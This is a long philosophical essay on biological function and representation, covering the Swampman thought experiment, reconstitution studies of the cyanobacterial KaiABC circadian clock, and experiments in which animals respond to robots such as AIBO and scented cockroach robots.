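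A designer's purpose may be the wrong source of a thing's function. Suppose a film company prints a living copy of an actor to use as a prop. If his heart's function depends on why the company made him, it is to make the prop look realistic. It is much more plausible that its function is to pump blood, as it would be if function depended on the heart that the printer copied. But a doctor treating him would not need to look up either the film company or the scan. If surgeons mistakenly used a perfect replica of the implant that had formed overnight by chance, as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also imagined, the patient would have no reason to complain.

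Schroeder argues in *Monsters Among Us* that some real animals raise the same problem as Swampman. Surgeons redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets and hamsters to parts of the brain that normally relay signals about sound or touch. The cortex that received these signals developed many features of a visual cortex, including a fairly regular map of the retina, and the animals behaved as though they could see, but poorly. If evolution alone gives a brain area its function, the function of a ferret's rewired auditory cortex is still to respond to sounds. Similarly, children who lose the left half of the brain in their first few years often recover much of their language, because parts of the right half that normally support visual memory take over.

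Millikan's theory allows a possible answer. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching its background, so it can have the function of producing a pattern that no chameleon has produced before. The cortex may likewise have the general function of processing whatever signals reach it. Schroeder objects that animals with such severe injuries usually died without offspring, so natural selection had no chance to favour brains that could cope with them.

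Learning is a better answer. If the ferret's cortex kept certain connections because they helped the animal find its way about, this history could give them visual functions. Schroeder points out that Swampman has no history of learning either. But he would soon acquire one, and after some weeks of trial and error his brain might have functions on this version of the etiological account too, much as Davidson's footnote suggests. His heart doesn't learn this way, so it would still have no function after forty years of pumping, even though he needed it to survive from the first day.

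### Functions that need no past

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't depend on history. We choose a capacity of the whole system and explain how the system manages it. A part's function is whatever it can do that, according to this explanation, contributes to the capacity. If we want to explain how Swampman's blood carries oxygen to his muscles, his heart's function is to pump, just as Davidson's was.

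But if we want to explain the noises in his chest, his heart's function is to thump. And a cancer researcher explaining how a tumour grows can assign functions to its blood vessels, though they do the patient no good. Cummins answered that an analysis is more valuable when it explains a complicated capacity by showing how simpler capacities of different kinds are organised to produce it. This is a reason to ignore thumping, but an analysis of tumour growth easily meets the standard. Observers' interests therefore determine which capacity to explain, but which parts contribute to that capacity is a matter of fact.

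The functions of a robot vacuum cleaner's parts also depend on what we are explaining. The vacuum measures its battery and drives back to its dock when the charge is low. The battery gauge has the function of sending it back in time if we are explaining how the vacuum keeps the flat clean all week, and the motor has the function of whining if we are explaining how it wakes the baby.

In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter tried to remove this choice by always using the same capacity, survival. On their account, a part has a function if it gives a creature a disposition that makes survival in its natural habitat more likely. A thing can have a disposition it never shows, as a glass can be fragile without breaking. Swampman's heart therefore has its function from the first moment, and so do the reflexes that would protect him from dangers he never meets.

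The term "natural habitat" causes the difficulty. Sweating cools a man who has plenty to drink, but in a desert without water it may make him die sooner. For ordinary humans, where humans have lived tells us which conditions are normal. Millikan argues that nothing comparable settles what is normal for Swampman, who doesn't belong to that group. We could use the place where he happens to be, but then his sweat glands might lose their function when he flew somewhere else.

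On this account, the function of the robot's gauge depends on where the docks are. In a flat with a dock, the gauge makes the robot more likely to keep running. But so does a bright casing that stops people treading on the robot, and hardness helps a pebble last. We need a reason to count a robot or a man, but not a pebble, as something that survives.

The *organisational account* tries to supply one. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set it out in 2009, with three conditions for a part's having an *organisational function*:

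- The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to.
- That organisation in turn produces and maintains the part.
- The system makes several different structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

Swampman's heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood to his lungs, gut and muscles, which supply the oxygen, food and movement that keep the heart alive. Lightning created the heart, so "produces" has to mean that his body continually renews the heart's tissue. If the word referred to the heart's origin, the past would matter again.

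The robot's gauge meets only the first condition. It helps to keep the robot running, but a factory made it, and if it breaks, someone else has to replace it. The robot renews only the charge in its battery, which it uses to reach the dock and recharge. A robot that did nothing but recharge would still depend on people for all its parts.

### Flames, blind eyes and milk

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts the wax and draws it up the wick as fuel. Mossio and his colleagues exclude the flame by their third condition because it doesn't make a variety of structures with different roles. Hurricanes are harder to exclude. Warm, moist air rises round the eye, and the resulting low pressure draws in more warm, moist air, so the storm has distinct regions that help keep one another going. These regions are much less varied than organs, but variety comes in degrees, so a hurricane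 might still have a few rudimentary functions. If it does, it should be able to malfunction, yet a weakening storm doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong.

Vestigial organs seem at first to be an easy case for the organisational account. A cave fish grows and nourishes eyes that cannot see. The eyes do nothing to maintain the fish, so on this account they have no function, as most biologists would say. An etiological account gives the same result only if it disregards selection in the distant past.

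But a heart that has just stopped does nothing for its owner either, and we don't want to call it vestigial. A defender of the organisational account can reply that the rest of the body still needs blood, whereas nothing in the cave fish needs an image. This reply works for Swampman's heart, since he will die within minutes unless somebody restarts it. It works less well for a damaged pineal gland, which someone may live with for decades. To claim that the gland should secrete melatonin, the defender has to show that the body still needs it, which the etiological account doesn't require.

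Traits that serve offspring pose a different problem. Producing milk uses a mother's energy and does nothing to maintain her. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno answered in 2011 that parents and offspring together form a larger system that maintains itself for longer than any one animal. Milk helps maintain that system, which in turn produces more mothers with milk glands. The answer is reasonable, but it lets us choose where to draw the system's boundary. It also makes Swampman's sperm a strange case, because he has no parents and the larger system would not exist until he had a child.

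### Standards of one's own

The organisational account makes clear what it means to say that organisms have norms of their own and machines don't. A failing heart threatens the body that renews it, so what the body needs to continue sets the standard by which the heart fails. When the vacuum cleaner misses its dock, it fails by the standards of its makers and users.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025) develop this contrast in *Agency at the Interface*. They look for a loop in which a system compresses the details of its own state into a few broad variables, which then restrict what its parts do. They stress that this involves no new physical force. In the governor of a steam engine, the angle of two spinning arms controls the steam valve, but the governor compresses no information. Some neural networks compress data but have no loop. Horibe and Suzuki think that large language models have both compression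 and a loop, but still count them as machines whose goals come from outside, because engineers defined an error and trained the models to reduce it.

Their main example of an organism with its own constraints is the bacterium *E. coli*. When the temperature rises, it reduces the activity of its respiration genes in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. When experimenters reversed the usual connection between heat and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. But this change happened in a population over generations, and no single bacterium revised its own rule, so the experiment gives at least as much support to the view that functions come from natural selection.

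Their treatment of machines has a similar problem. If a language model's goals are external because engineers trained it, that reason depends on the model's history. Lightning could in principle produce an untrained model with exactly the same organisation. To distinguish both models from a bacterium without appealing to history, we have to point to something they both lack, such as a role in making or repairing the hardware they run on.

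Horibe and Suzuki suggest that a genuinely autonomous artificial agent would have to satisfy requirements that arise from its own organisation, and that it should have to maintain this organisation to continue existing. They recommend looking at simulations of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that autopoietic theory defines a living thing as one that continually produces both its own network of processes and the boundary, such as a cell membrane, that separates it from its surroundings.

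A vacuum cleaner of this kind would collect materials and use them to rebuild its own gauge, motors and casing. If the gauge failed, the robot's battery would run out and everything it had been rebuilding would decay, so the gauge would meet all three conditions, even if engineers had designed the first one. So present machines lack norms of their own, but not simply because they are machines. It is less clear that a simulated cell would have its own norms, because it can maintain its simulated membrane only while people maintain the computer.

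### When the copy goes wrong

If nobody came to the swamp, Swampman's heart and the rest of his body would still keep each other going. A surgeon and a cannibal would want different things from his organs, but both could find out what would happen to him if his heart stopped. An exact duplicate with a different history can therefore have a heart that works or fails by the same standard as the original's. The etiological account is right that the two hearts exist for different reasons, but a heart attack would be as bad for Swampman as for Davidson.

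Suppose that on his first evening Swampman greets a woman in the garden as his wife, but she is his wife's sister Elise, as in an example of Millikan's. This is a mistake only if he had a particular woman in mind, and he has never met either of them. Millikan seems right that only history could connect his thought to one woman rather than to someone who looks just like her. But suppose he reaches for a branch to steady himself, and it is only a shadow. He falls into the water because the state that guided his hand did not fit what was in front of him. His present organisation can explain why that was an error, even if it leaves some doubt about whether the state was about a branch or just something to hold.

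An accidental copy of the vacuum cleaner would drive to the nearest dock as reliably as the original. But if it missed the dock and its battery ran flat, there would be no standard by which it had failed, unless someone had started using it to clean the floor.

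## One bacterial clock in a cell, a test tube, a vesicle and another species

Swampman is imaginary, but biochemists have taken a real clock out of the organism in which it evolved and run it in places where it has nothing to do. The clock belongs to *Synechococcus elongatus*, a single-celled cyanobacterium that lives by photosynthesis. Its core is three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, named after a Japanese word for "cycle". Since 2005, researchers have run these proteins in test tubes, in another species of bacterium and in artificial cells. The proteins go through much the same cycle everywhere. If they tell the time of day in some of these places but not in others, the difference must come from something besides the cycle.

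### How three proteins take a day

Six copies of KaiC join to form a double ring. Each copy has two sites, a threonine and a serine, that can hold a phosphate group. KaiC can attach phosphates to itself and remove them again, and the other two proteins determine which it does. *Cooperative Binding of KaiB to the KaiC Hexamer Ensures Accurate Circadian Clock* gives the order in which the sites fill and empty, and the cycle as a whole runs like this:

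1. Early in the day, both sites are empty. KaiA binds to KaiC's tail, which makes KaiC attach phosphates to itself.
2. The threonine gets its phosphate first and the serine second.
3. Once both sites are full, KaiC changes shape and exposes a place where KaiB can bind.
4. KaiB binds, and the three proteins form a night-time complex in which KaiA no longer stimulates KaiC.
5. KaiC loses the phosphate on the threonine and then the one on the serine. KaiB comes off, and the cycle starts again.

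KaiC is half phosphorylated twice a day, once as phosphorylation rises and once as it falls, so the amount of phosphate alone does not distinguish morning from evening. The phosphate is on the threonine in one case and on the serine in the other, so its position does distinguish them.

The cycle takes about 24 hours because KaiC works very slowly. The cycle also speeds up very little as the temperature rises. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism and reconstitution of circadian transcription in cyanobacteria*, measured a period of 23.7 hours at 25 °C and 20.2 hours at 35 °C in a test-tube version of the clock. Many chemical reactions go at least twice as fast when the temperature rises by ten degrees, and a doubling in speed would have cut the period to less than twelve hours.

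### Keeping time and telling the time of day

A clock *keeps time* if its cycles all last about equally long. It *tells the time of day* only if its position in the cycle also matches the sun's and something uses that match to act at the right hour.

A calculation shows how much depends on the match. Robu, Salge and colleagues (2018), in *Time as It Could Be Measured in Artificial Living Systems*, studied the simplest possible clocks and scored them by *mutual information*, written I(S;T), which is the number of bits that someone who did not know the time T would learn, on average, from one look at the clock's state S. One of their clocks has two states, "up" and "down", and at its most regular it changes state at every tick. It always starts "up" at tick 0, so "up" means that the number of ticks is even and "down" means that it is odd. One look therefore gives one bit. If the clock instead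 starts in either state with equal probability, it still changes state at every tick, but "up" has a probability of ½ at all times. One look then gives no information about the time, and I(S;T) is zero.

Something therefore has to set the clock's phase, its position in the cycle. An outside cycle such as day and night can reset an internal rhythm, a process called *entrainment*. According to UChicago Medicine's *Bacterial circadian clocks set by metabolism, not light*, the Kai proteins respond to the cell's metabolism, not to light itself. Photosynthesis supplies the cell with ATP, the molecule it uses as fuel. After dark, ATP falls relative to ADP, its spent form, and the Kai proteins are sensitive to this ratio. Fang and colleagues could reset their test-tube clock by adding ADP at the right point in the cycle.

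An entrained cell can keep telling the time for a while without the sun, like a watch set last week. But in constant light, a mutant whose cycle lasts 22 hours gains two hours a day. After three days its clock still runs as steadily as before but tells the wrong time. It is six hours fast, so the cell prepares for night at about noon.

Conversely, a system that cannot sustain a rhythm may still be able to indicate the time. *From primordial clocks to circadian oscillators* discusses bacteria that have KaiB and KaiC but no KaiA. Some studies suggest that these bacteria have only an hourglass, a timer that needs a daily cue from the environment to restart. If dawn restarts it, the timer can indicate how far the day has gone, though it stops in constant conditions. KaiA was the last of the three proteins to evolve. *Reconstruction of the ancient cyanobacterial proto-circadian clock system KaiABC*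 reports no rhythm in rebuilt ancestral forms of the proteins, but a period of about 22 hours in the modern set.

### What the clock does for the cell

In the living cell, two more proteins, SasA and CikA, relay the clock's state to a third, RpaA, by adding phosphate to RpaA or removing it. RpaA binds to DNA only when it carries phosphate. Fang and colleagues found that its effect depends on exactly where it binds. Near the start of the *kaiBC* genes, which are most active at dusk, it helps recruit RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, and so increases copying about fivefold. At *purF*, which is most active at dawn, it blocks the site where the polymerase would bind. The same signal can therefore turn dusk genes on and dawn genes off. At least 70 per cent of the organism's genome follows a daily rhythm, and the clock also restricts when the cell can divide.

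Biologists made bacterial strains compete to find out whether it matters that the clock matches the sun. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* describes mutants with periods of about 22 and 30 hours, each caused by a small change in one of the *kai* genes. Grown separately, the strains multiplied at about the same rate, both in constant light and in cycles of light and dark. The experimenters then mixed strains, diluted the cultures at intervals so that they kept growing, and recorded which strain took over. They used artificial days of 22 hours (11 light, 11 dark) and 30 hours (15 light, 15 dark) as well as ordinary ones. In a 24-hour day, mutants with fast, slow or missing clocks lost to the normal strain over about 50 generations, as *The Circadian Clock Improves Fitness in the Fruit Fly, Drosophila melanogaster* recounts. In artificial days, the strain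 whose period was closer to the length of the day had the advantage.

*Spectres of Clock Evolution* reports that strains with a clock beat strains without one in cycles of light and dark, but not in constant light. This surprised many biologists, who had expected a clock to help a cell anywhere by keeping its internal processes in order. The clock seems to help the cell by telling the time of day, and keeping time is only a means to that. It can even become a burden. In *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria*, researchers grew cyanobacteria in continuous light for 1,200 generations, and mutations in the control of the clock produced a strain that grew far better.

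### Out of the cell

In 2005, Nakajima and colleagues mixed purified KaiA, KaiB and KaiC with ATP, and KaiC gained and lost phosphate in a steady daily rhythm. *Monomer-Shuffling and Allosteric Transition in KaiC Circadian Oscillation* points out that the mixture contained no DNA or RNA and that the amount of protein stayed the same. The rhythm therefore couldn't have come from genes whose proteins switch them off, which many biologists had thought was the source of such rhythms. In *Elucidating the Ticking of an In Vitro Circadian Clockwork*, Mori, Williams and colleagues (2007) used electron microscopes to follow how the proteins joined and separated during the cycle. Such a clock starts at whatever hour somebody mixes the ingredients, and nothing else in the tube depends on the clock's state.

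Chavan, Swan and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstitution of an intact clock reveals mechanisms of circadian timekeeping*, added SasA, CikA, RpaA and a piece of DNA. Using fluorescent labels, they watched RpaA attach to the DNA and come off again in a daily rhythm for many days. They describe circadian clocks as providing an "internal representation of local time". That may be right for cells, but a tube mixed at midnight and one mixed at noon will be twelve hours out of phase, and whether either matches local time makes no difference to what happens in the tube.

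The DNA in that experiment had no polymerase to copy it, and in 2026 Fang and colleagues supplied one. They could not keep the bacterium's own polymerase working for days, so they used a simpler one from a virus called T7. RpaA cannot attract this enzyme but can block it, so they placed RpaA's binding sites just beyond the point where the enzyme starts. The gene they used makes an RNA called Broccoli, which glows when it binds a dye. The rate of production rose and fell about once every 24 hours for more than two days. Six proteins were enough: the three Kai proteins, CikA, RpaA and the polymerase. The clock here controls the production of an RNA that nothing in the tube needs.

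A test tube holds billions of times as much liquid as a bacterium, so Li, LiWang and Subramaniam (2025), in *Reconstitution of circadian clock in synthetic cells reveals principles of timekeeping*, put the three Kai proteins into vesicles, tiny bubbles with a fatty membrane. The vesicles were between 2 and 10 thousandths of a millimetre across, the smallest about as big as a cyanobacterium. Half of the KaiB carried a label that dims when KaiB binds to KaiC, so a vesicle with a working clock was bright during the clock's day and dim during its night.

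The researchers called the proportion of vesicles with a rhythm the clock's *fidelity*. Among the smallest vesicles, it was 7 per cent with the usual test-tube amount of protein and 70 per cent with two and a half times as much. Living cells have about twice the test-tube amount. In a test tube, the clock runs with only three-quarters of the usual amount because all the protein is in one pool. Vesicles each get a different share, and some get too little of one protein for the cycle to run. KaiB also sticks to the membrane, which leaves less of it for the clock. A vesicle 2 thousandths of a millimetre across has five times as much membrane for its volume as one 10 thousandths across, so it loses a larger share of its KaiB.

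The periods of the working vesicles spanned four hours, so after four cycles the fastest would be about sixteen hours ahead of the slowest. Li and colleagues built a mathematical model that reproduced these results, then added SasA and CikA, two proteins missing from the vesicles that make up for shortages of KaiB and KaiA. With these proteins, nearly every simulated cell kept time, as real ones do, but the cells still drifted apart over four days. Without sunlight, they stayed in step only when the model also included the feedback loop, likewise missing from the vesicles, in which the clock controls the genes for KaiB and KaiC.

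In the remaining experiment, described in *Transplantability of a circadian clock to a noncircadian organism*, Chen, Lubkowicz and colleagues (2015) put the cyanobacterial clock into a living host, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has no daily rhythm of its own. According to Williams, in *Circadian Clock Transplant*, both the phosphate on KaiC and the activity of a reporter gene rose and fell over 24 hours. A reporter gene makes a product that researchers can easily measure, and here that product was of no benefit to the cell. The Wyss Institute hoped that such bacteria might one day release drugs at a chosen point in a patient's daily rhythm, or help travellers with jet lag.

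| Setting | What sets the phase | What uses the output | Who put the clock there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacterium | day and night, through the cell's ATP | most of its genes, and cell division | nobody; the cell inherited it |
| Three proteins in a tube (2005) | the start of the reaction | nothing | biochemists |
| Clock in *E. coli* (2015) | conditions in the culture, not the sun | a reporter gene | engineers, though each cell makes its own proteins |
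| Tube with output proteins and DNA (2021) | the start of the reaction | RpaA, on DNA that nothing copies | biochemists |
| Vesicles (2025) | the start of the reaction | nothing | biochemists |
| Tube with gene control (2026) | the start of the reaction, or added ADP | a viral polymerase that makes a glowing RNA | biochemists |

### Does anything here represent the time of day?

For Bechtel, a clock represents the time of day if it carries information about it and a control system uses that information. He developed this view in reply to the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who had argued that the governor of a steam engine needs no representations, because equations describe everything it does. One of them gives the acceleration of the governor's arms:

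φ″ = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − rφ′

Here φ is the angle of the arms, φ′ and φ″ are its rate of change and acceleration, and ω is the speed of the engine. The other letters stand for gearing (n), gravity (g), the length of the arms (l) and friction (r). Bechtel's reply uses a result by the philosopher Nielsen, who solved the same equation for the engine's speed:

ω = (1/n) √[(φ″ + (g/l) sin φ + rφ′) / (cos φ sin φ)]

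The motion of the arms at any moment therefore determines the speed of the engine at that moment. The angle alone is not enough, because the arms pass through the same angle when rising and falling, just as KaiC is half full twice a day. One critic objected that only we find it useful to call the arms a representation. Bechtel answered that the valve has no other connection to the engine's speed, and that Watt put the arms there because they respond to the speed and can move the valve.

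The cyanobacterium fits this account well. Light sets the clock, KaiC's state corresponds to the hour, and RpaA uses that state to control genes. Bechtel allows a clock to run for long periods without any cue, but adds that a controller does not represent the system it controls if nothing in that system ever affects the controller. By a similar standard, the tube of 2005 represents nothing. The tube of 2026 is harder to judge. If a researcher added ADP to it every evening, its phase would match the local time and it would control a polymerase, so it would seem to meet Bechtel's conditions. But no hour would be wrong for making Broccoli. His account explains how such a tube could carry information about the time of day, but not why an error in it would matter.

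Many philosophers think that simple representations arise from signals, like the beaver's tail slap, that carry information about the world to a receiver. In *Representation Without Informative Signalling*, Viera argues that the clock in mammals, a cluster of cells at the base of the brain, is a counterexample. He describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect heat at a certain time of day and lowered their body temperature beforehand. After researchers damaged the clock, the rats still lowered their temperature, but at the wrong times.

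Viera distinguishes having information from transmitting it. Some tumours turn nearby brain tissue blue, so the colour carries information about the tumour, but no other part of the brain responds to the colour. He thinks something similar is true of the time of day. The part of the clock that controls the hormone melatonin releases the same mixture of chemicals whenever it becomes active. When the seasons or mealtimes change, the clock alters when it releases the mixture but not its contents. The same output can therefore occur at several times of day, so a receiver cannot get the time from it. Only the clock as a whole has a stable relation to the time. Viera concludes that it represents the time of day in order to control behaviour, though it never sends the time to anything else.

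One reply is that the output is a command, such as "make melatonin", which is appropriate only when conditions are right for sleep. Viera agrees that this would give the output content, but the content would be about sleep, not the time. His argument also depends on details of the mammalian brain. In the cyanobacterium, the phosphate on RpaA rises and falls with the clock, and RpaA acts on genes with different peak times. When days are regular, the phosphate level carries some information about the hour, and the genes respond to it. So the bacterium may well use informative signals, even if a clock can represent the time without them.

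We could also say that the signals are about the future, for example that dawn is coming. Dawn cannot cause a signal that comes before it, but the signal can still carry information about dawn. Viera, in *The Sense of Time*, uses an example from Dretske to show that information does not require such a cause. Two televisions in separate rooms receive the same broadcast. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one knows what is on the other. Information depends on how probable one thing is given the other, and in an entrained cell the state of KaiC before dawn makes it very probable that light will soon follow.

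The competition experiments give some support to this option. A 22-hour day has no ordinary hours for a clock to get right, yet strains with a 22-hour period still had an advantage, because they were ready for the next change of light. This option also makes error easy to define, since a cell that prepares for dawn is wrong if the lights stay off.

Plants have daily clocks too. In 1729, the French scientist de Mairan reported that mimosa leaves went on opening and closing every day even in constant darkness. In *Pictures, Plants, and Propositions*, Morgan (2019) argues that plant clocks count as representations on the best-developed theories of representation. Morgan adds that the usual reasons for thinking that perceptions and pictures have *propositional* content, the kind that a whole sentence expresses, also apply to plant clocks, and that these clocks guide what the plant does in much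 the way that beliefs are supposed to. It would follow that plants, which seem to have no minds, have something like beliefs. Other philosophers would find that absurd, so Morgan concludes that there is no shared understanding of what a belief-like state is.

This shows that being able to represent the time is a poor test for having a mind, so there is good reason to ask about the two separately. It does not show that plants believe anything, and Morgan does not claim that it does. In a note, he goes further and suggests that clock behaviour may be impossible to explain without content, because biologists have to distinguish the actual day from an organism's "subjective" day. But we can define the subjective day as the part of the cycle that would fall in daylight if the clock were entrained. Fang and colleagues use the term for proteins in a tube, and they explain the rhythm with only binding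 and phosphate.

### Where the three accounts disagree

The dispute so far concerns what the clock's states are about. A further question is whether the clock has the function of telling the time and, if so, what gives it that function.

| Setting | Interpretation | Past effects (etiological) | Present organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacterium in day and night | tells the time to anyone who can read it | yes; matching the sun helped its ancestors | yes; it helps the cell that makes it |
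| Cyanobacterium in constant light | depends on which time the observer wants | yes; a clock that drifts is failing | no, as long as matching the sun does not help |
| Tubes and vesicles | tells the time if someone sets it and reads it | the proteins keep their old job but cannot do it there | no; there is nothing alive to maintain |
| *E. coli* | tells the time if someone sets it and reads it | an evolved job and a designed one, which may conflict | no; the cell makes the clock but gets nothing from it |

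All three accounts are consistent with saying that the wild cyanobacterium tells the time, so that case gives no reason to prefer one of them. They first differ over a cell kept in constant light, where the clock drifts. On the etiological account, the drifting clock still has its function, as an injured pineal gland does. On the organisational account, the clock loses its function when it stops helping the cell, though a defender might say that the clock keeps its function if darkness will return.

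The experiments also leave some doubt about how much the clock helps the individual cell, even on normal days. Mutants with the wrong period grew as fast as other strains until they had to compete, which fits an account based on selection better than one based on self-maintenance. But Fang and colleagues had to halve the light and shorten the entrainment for strains with defective RpaA, because these cells tolerate cycles of light and dark poorly. This suggests that the clock's output does help keep a cell alive, unless RpaA has other functions unrelated to timekeeping.

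The proteins in the tubes have an indirect evolutionary history. Fang and colleagues made them in *E. coli* from cyanobacterial genes, so these molecules had never been inside a cyanobacterium. Unlike Swampman's heart, though, they are copies of a type that natural selection favoured. A defender of the etiological account can therefore say that KaiC in a tube has a function, just as a heart in a surgeon's dish does.

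In *E. coli*, the clock's evolved function and its designed one may require different things. Suppose an engineered strain releases a drug in a patient's gut at a set point in his daily rhythm, and he flies from Tokyo to Lisbon. For the drug to work, the bacteria should stay on his body's time until it adjusts. But the Kai proteins evolved to match the sun, and Lisbon is nine hours behind Tokyo. His doctor would call a clock on Lisbon time wrong, while a biologist who considered only the proteins' ancestry would call it right. The organisational account doesn't settle which of them is right, because the bacterium does equally well either way. The bacterium makes a clock that doesn't help it, whereas the robot vacuum is helped by a battery gauge that it cannot make.

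### An experiment with accidental wiring

An experiment in *E. coli* could separate the accounts further. Researchers would give a large population the genes for the whole clock, including RpaA, and insert RpaA's binding sites at random places in the cells' DNA. They would feed the cells at the same hour every day, which might entrain the clock through the cells' ATP, and expose them to a damaging dose of salt every evening. Most insertions would do nothing or cause harm, but in a few cells the clock might happen to switch on a protective gene shortly before the salt arrived.

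In the first such cell, nobody chose this connection and no ancestor benefited from it, but it helps to keep the cell alive. On the organisational account, it therefore has a function that evening. On Neander's version of the etiological account, it has no function yet, just as the new enzyme had none in the first bacterium to survive an antibiotic, though it could acquire one in the cell's descendants. If the researchers later stopped adding salt, the connection would lose its organisational function at once but keep any etiological function it had acquired, at least until selection had been absent for a long time. A second population would get salt at random hours. Its clocks would keep time just as well, but no connection to them could help a cell prepare for the salt.

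The researchers could freeze the first successful cell and compare it with a genetically identical descendant a hundred generations later. In the same conditions, the two should survive the same evenings and fail in the same way if the salt came in the morning. The etiological account would explain why the descendant has so many relatives with the same connection. But to predict which connections will spread, the researchers would have to measure how much each connection helps a cell before that connection has any history of selection. The same cells would survive the night if the researchers left the incubator unattended.

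## Robots that animals treat as their own kind

Animals, like people, sometimes respond to machines as though they were alive. Bees follow a dancing robot, cockroaches settle beside a scented box on wheels, and dogs growl at a mechanical dog. Biologists use such machines to find out how animals recognise and influence one another. Their experiments also bear on the view that a machine has capacities only because people interpret it that way, since the animals respond without knowing what the machine's makers intended or having any theory of what it is.

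### A red rod and a gull's head

The method is older than robots. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his co-workers showed model fish to male sticklebacks defending a territory. The males attacked crude shapes with a red underside more than an accurate model without the red. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to be fed, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call a stimulus *supernormal* if it triggers a stronger response than the natural one.

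The rod looks much less like a gull than the model head does, and it cannot feed a chick. How strongly an animal responds to an object is therefore a poor guide to how closely the object resembles the real thing or to what it can do. Frohnwieser, Murray and colleagues give similar examples from work with robots in *Using Robots to Understand Animal Cognition* (2016). Live sticklebacks will follow even flat replicas of sticklebacks. In mate-choice experiments with túngara frogs, an inflating throat pouch seems to matter more than a realistic body.

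When an animal takes a machine for a fellow, a rival or a predator, there are three different things we might conclude:

- The animal responds to certain cues, such as a red patch.
- The machine plays a causal role for the animal that a living thing normally plays, such as leading it somewhere.
- The machine has the capacity that its living model has, such as finding food or hunting.

The chicks' pecking supports only the conclusion about cues. The rod does not play a parent's role, because the chick gets nothing to eat.

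### A robot dog that was too slow

Discover's *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?* describes an experiment with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. Frédéric Kaplan of Sony, working with the dog researchers Ádám Miklósi and Enikő Kubinyi, tested 40 pet dogs. Each dog met a real puppy, a plain AIBO, an AIBO in a fur cover that smelled of a puppy's sleeping box, and a toy car that moved at a dog's speed.

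Adult dogs were quicker to approach the puppy and the furry AIBO than the plain AIBO or the car. When there was no food in the room, young dogs growled at the puppy and at AIBO, with or without fur, but not at the car. A doglike shape and way of moving therefore made some difference, and the fur made more. But the fur changed AIBO's smell as well as its appearance, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

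The dogs treated AIBO like another dog in some ways, but Discover's conclusion that they saw it as one, at least to begin with, is too strong. With meat in the room, they growled a little at the furry robot and much more at the puppy. Some dogs invited AIBO to play, waited a second and gave up when it didn't respond. AIBO was more convincing as a rival than as a playmate. Its program made it walk towards stationary red objects, so it plodded towards a red plate of meat while a Belgian shepherd growled at it. The shepherd jumped over the plate and attacked. The robot really was approaching the meat, as a rival would, although it couldn't eat it.

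### How many cockroaches is a robot worth?

*Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (Halloy, Sempo and colleagues, 2007) reports more success with machines that look nothing like insects. American cockroaches rest together in dark places. The researchers put groups of 16 in a round arena a metre across, with two discs hung above it as shelters, one darker than the other. After three hours, about three-quarters of the groups had clearly settled on one shelter, and 73 per cent of those had chosen the darker one.

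No cockroach leads the others or compares the shelters. Each one wanders in and out, and how soon it leaves depends on the darkness and the company. In the researchers' model, a cockroach leaves a shelter at the rate

θ / (1 + ρ((x + βr)/S)²)

Here x and r are the numbers of cockroaches and robots under the shelter, and S is the number of cockroaches it can hold. The highest possible rate, θ, is lower in a dark shelter, and ρ measures how much company affects the rate. One robot counts as β cockroaches. Each animal that stays makes the others stay longer, so a small difference between the shelters can determine where the whole group ends up.

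The researchers then replaced four of the 16 cockroaches with robots wrapped in paper that carried the scent of male cockroaches. The robots followed the same kind of rule but favoured light. In trials with a clear choice, the mixed groups chose the lighter shelter 61 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for cockroaches alone. In the other 39 per cent of the mixed-group trials, the robots ended up under the darker shelter with the cockroaches, because the robots also responded to company.

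Scent was the crucial cue. On average, a cockroach stayed in contact with another cockroach for 9.5 seconds, with a scented robot for 7.5 and with an unscented one for 2.5. Halloy and colleagues set β at 1, which means that a scented robot influences a cockroach as much as another cockroach does. Their measurements suggest its influence was rather weaker. The leaving rates they recorded under a light shelter imply that a cockroach stayed for about 15 seconds alone, 24 with another cockroach and 18 with a robot.

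Even so, the shift in the groups' choices shows that the robots played the causal role of group members. The robots could also choose a shelter, in a modest sense. The evidence for this is their design, which let each one measure the light, detect its neighbours and adjust how long it stayed, and the trials in which they followed the cockroaches into the dark. The cockroaches' acceptance of the robots doesn't show that they could choose, since in another test cockroaches also gathered around a scented robot that never moved. In more than 66 per cent of those trials, at least four-fifths of the cockroaches ended up under its shelter.

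### Does the animal have to accept the robot?

Datteri (2020), in *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics*, contrasts these experiments with research that uses a robot bat to test a theory of how bats avoid obstacles. The robot bat stands in for the animal under study, whereas in the interactive experiments researchers study a live animal and use the robot as a stimulus. Datteri calls a study *proximal* if it draws conclusions only about how animals respond to a robot, and *distal* if it also draws conclusions about how they respond to one another.

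Datteri's example of a proximal study used a robotic fish behind a transparent panel. The experimenters varied its appearance and movement separately. Live zebrafish were attracted to a realistic replica that moved in three dimensions, but not to the same replica when it was still, nor to a transparent model that moved. In a distal study, a robot covered in a dead starling's skin turned towards an empty compartment, and live starlings became more likely to look there too. The experimenters concluded that starlings recognise where other starlings are directing their attention. Datteri points out that this conclusion follows only if the robot moves as a starling does when it looks at something, and if the effect doesn't come from some other peculiarity of the robot, such as a missing smell.

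Datteri (2021), in *Interactive biorobotics*, asks whether a useful robot has to resemble the animal and whether the animal has to accept it as one of its own. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* (2022) sensibly answers that a robot standing in for an animal should be similar to it in the relevant features of body or behaviour, but that some experiments use robots that aren't models of any living thing. Acceptance seems even less necessary, because a rejection can be just as informative. The dogs' loss of interest in AIBO showed that a playmate has to respond quickly, and the short contacts with unscented robots showed how much cockroaches depend on scent.

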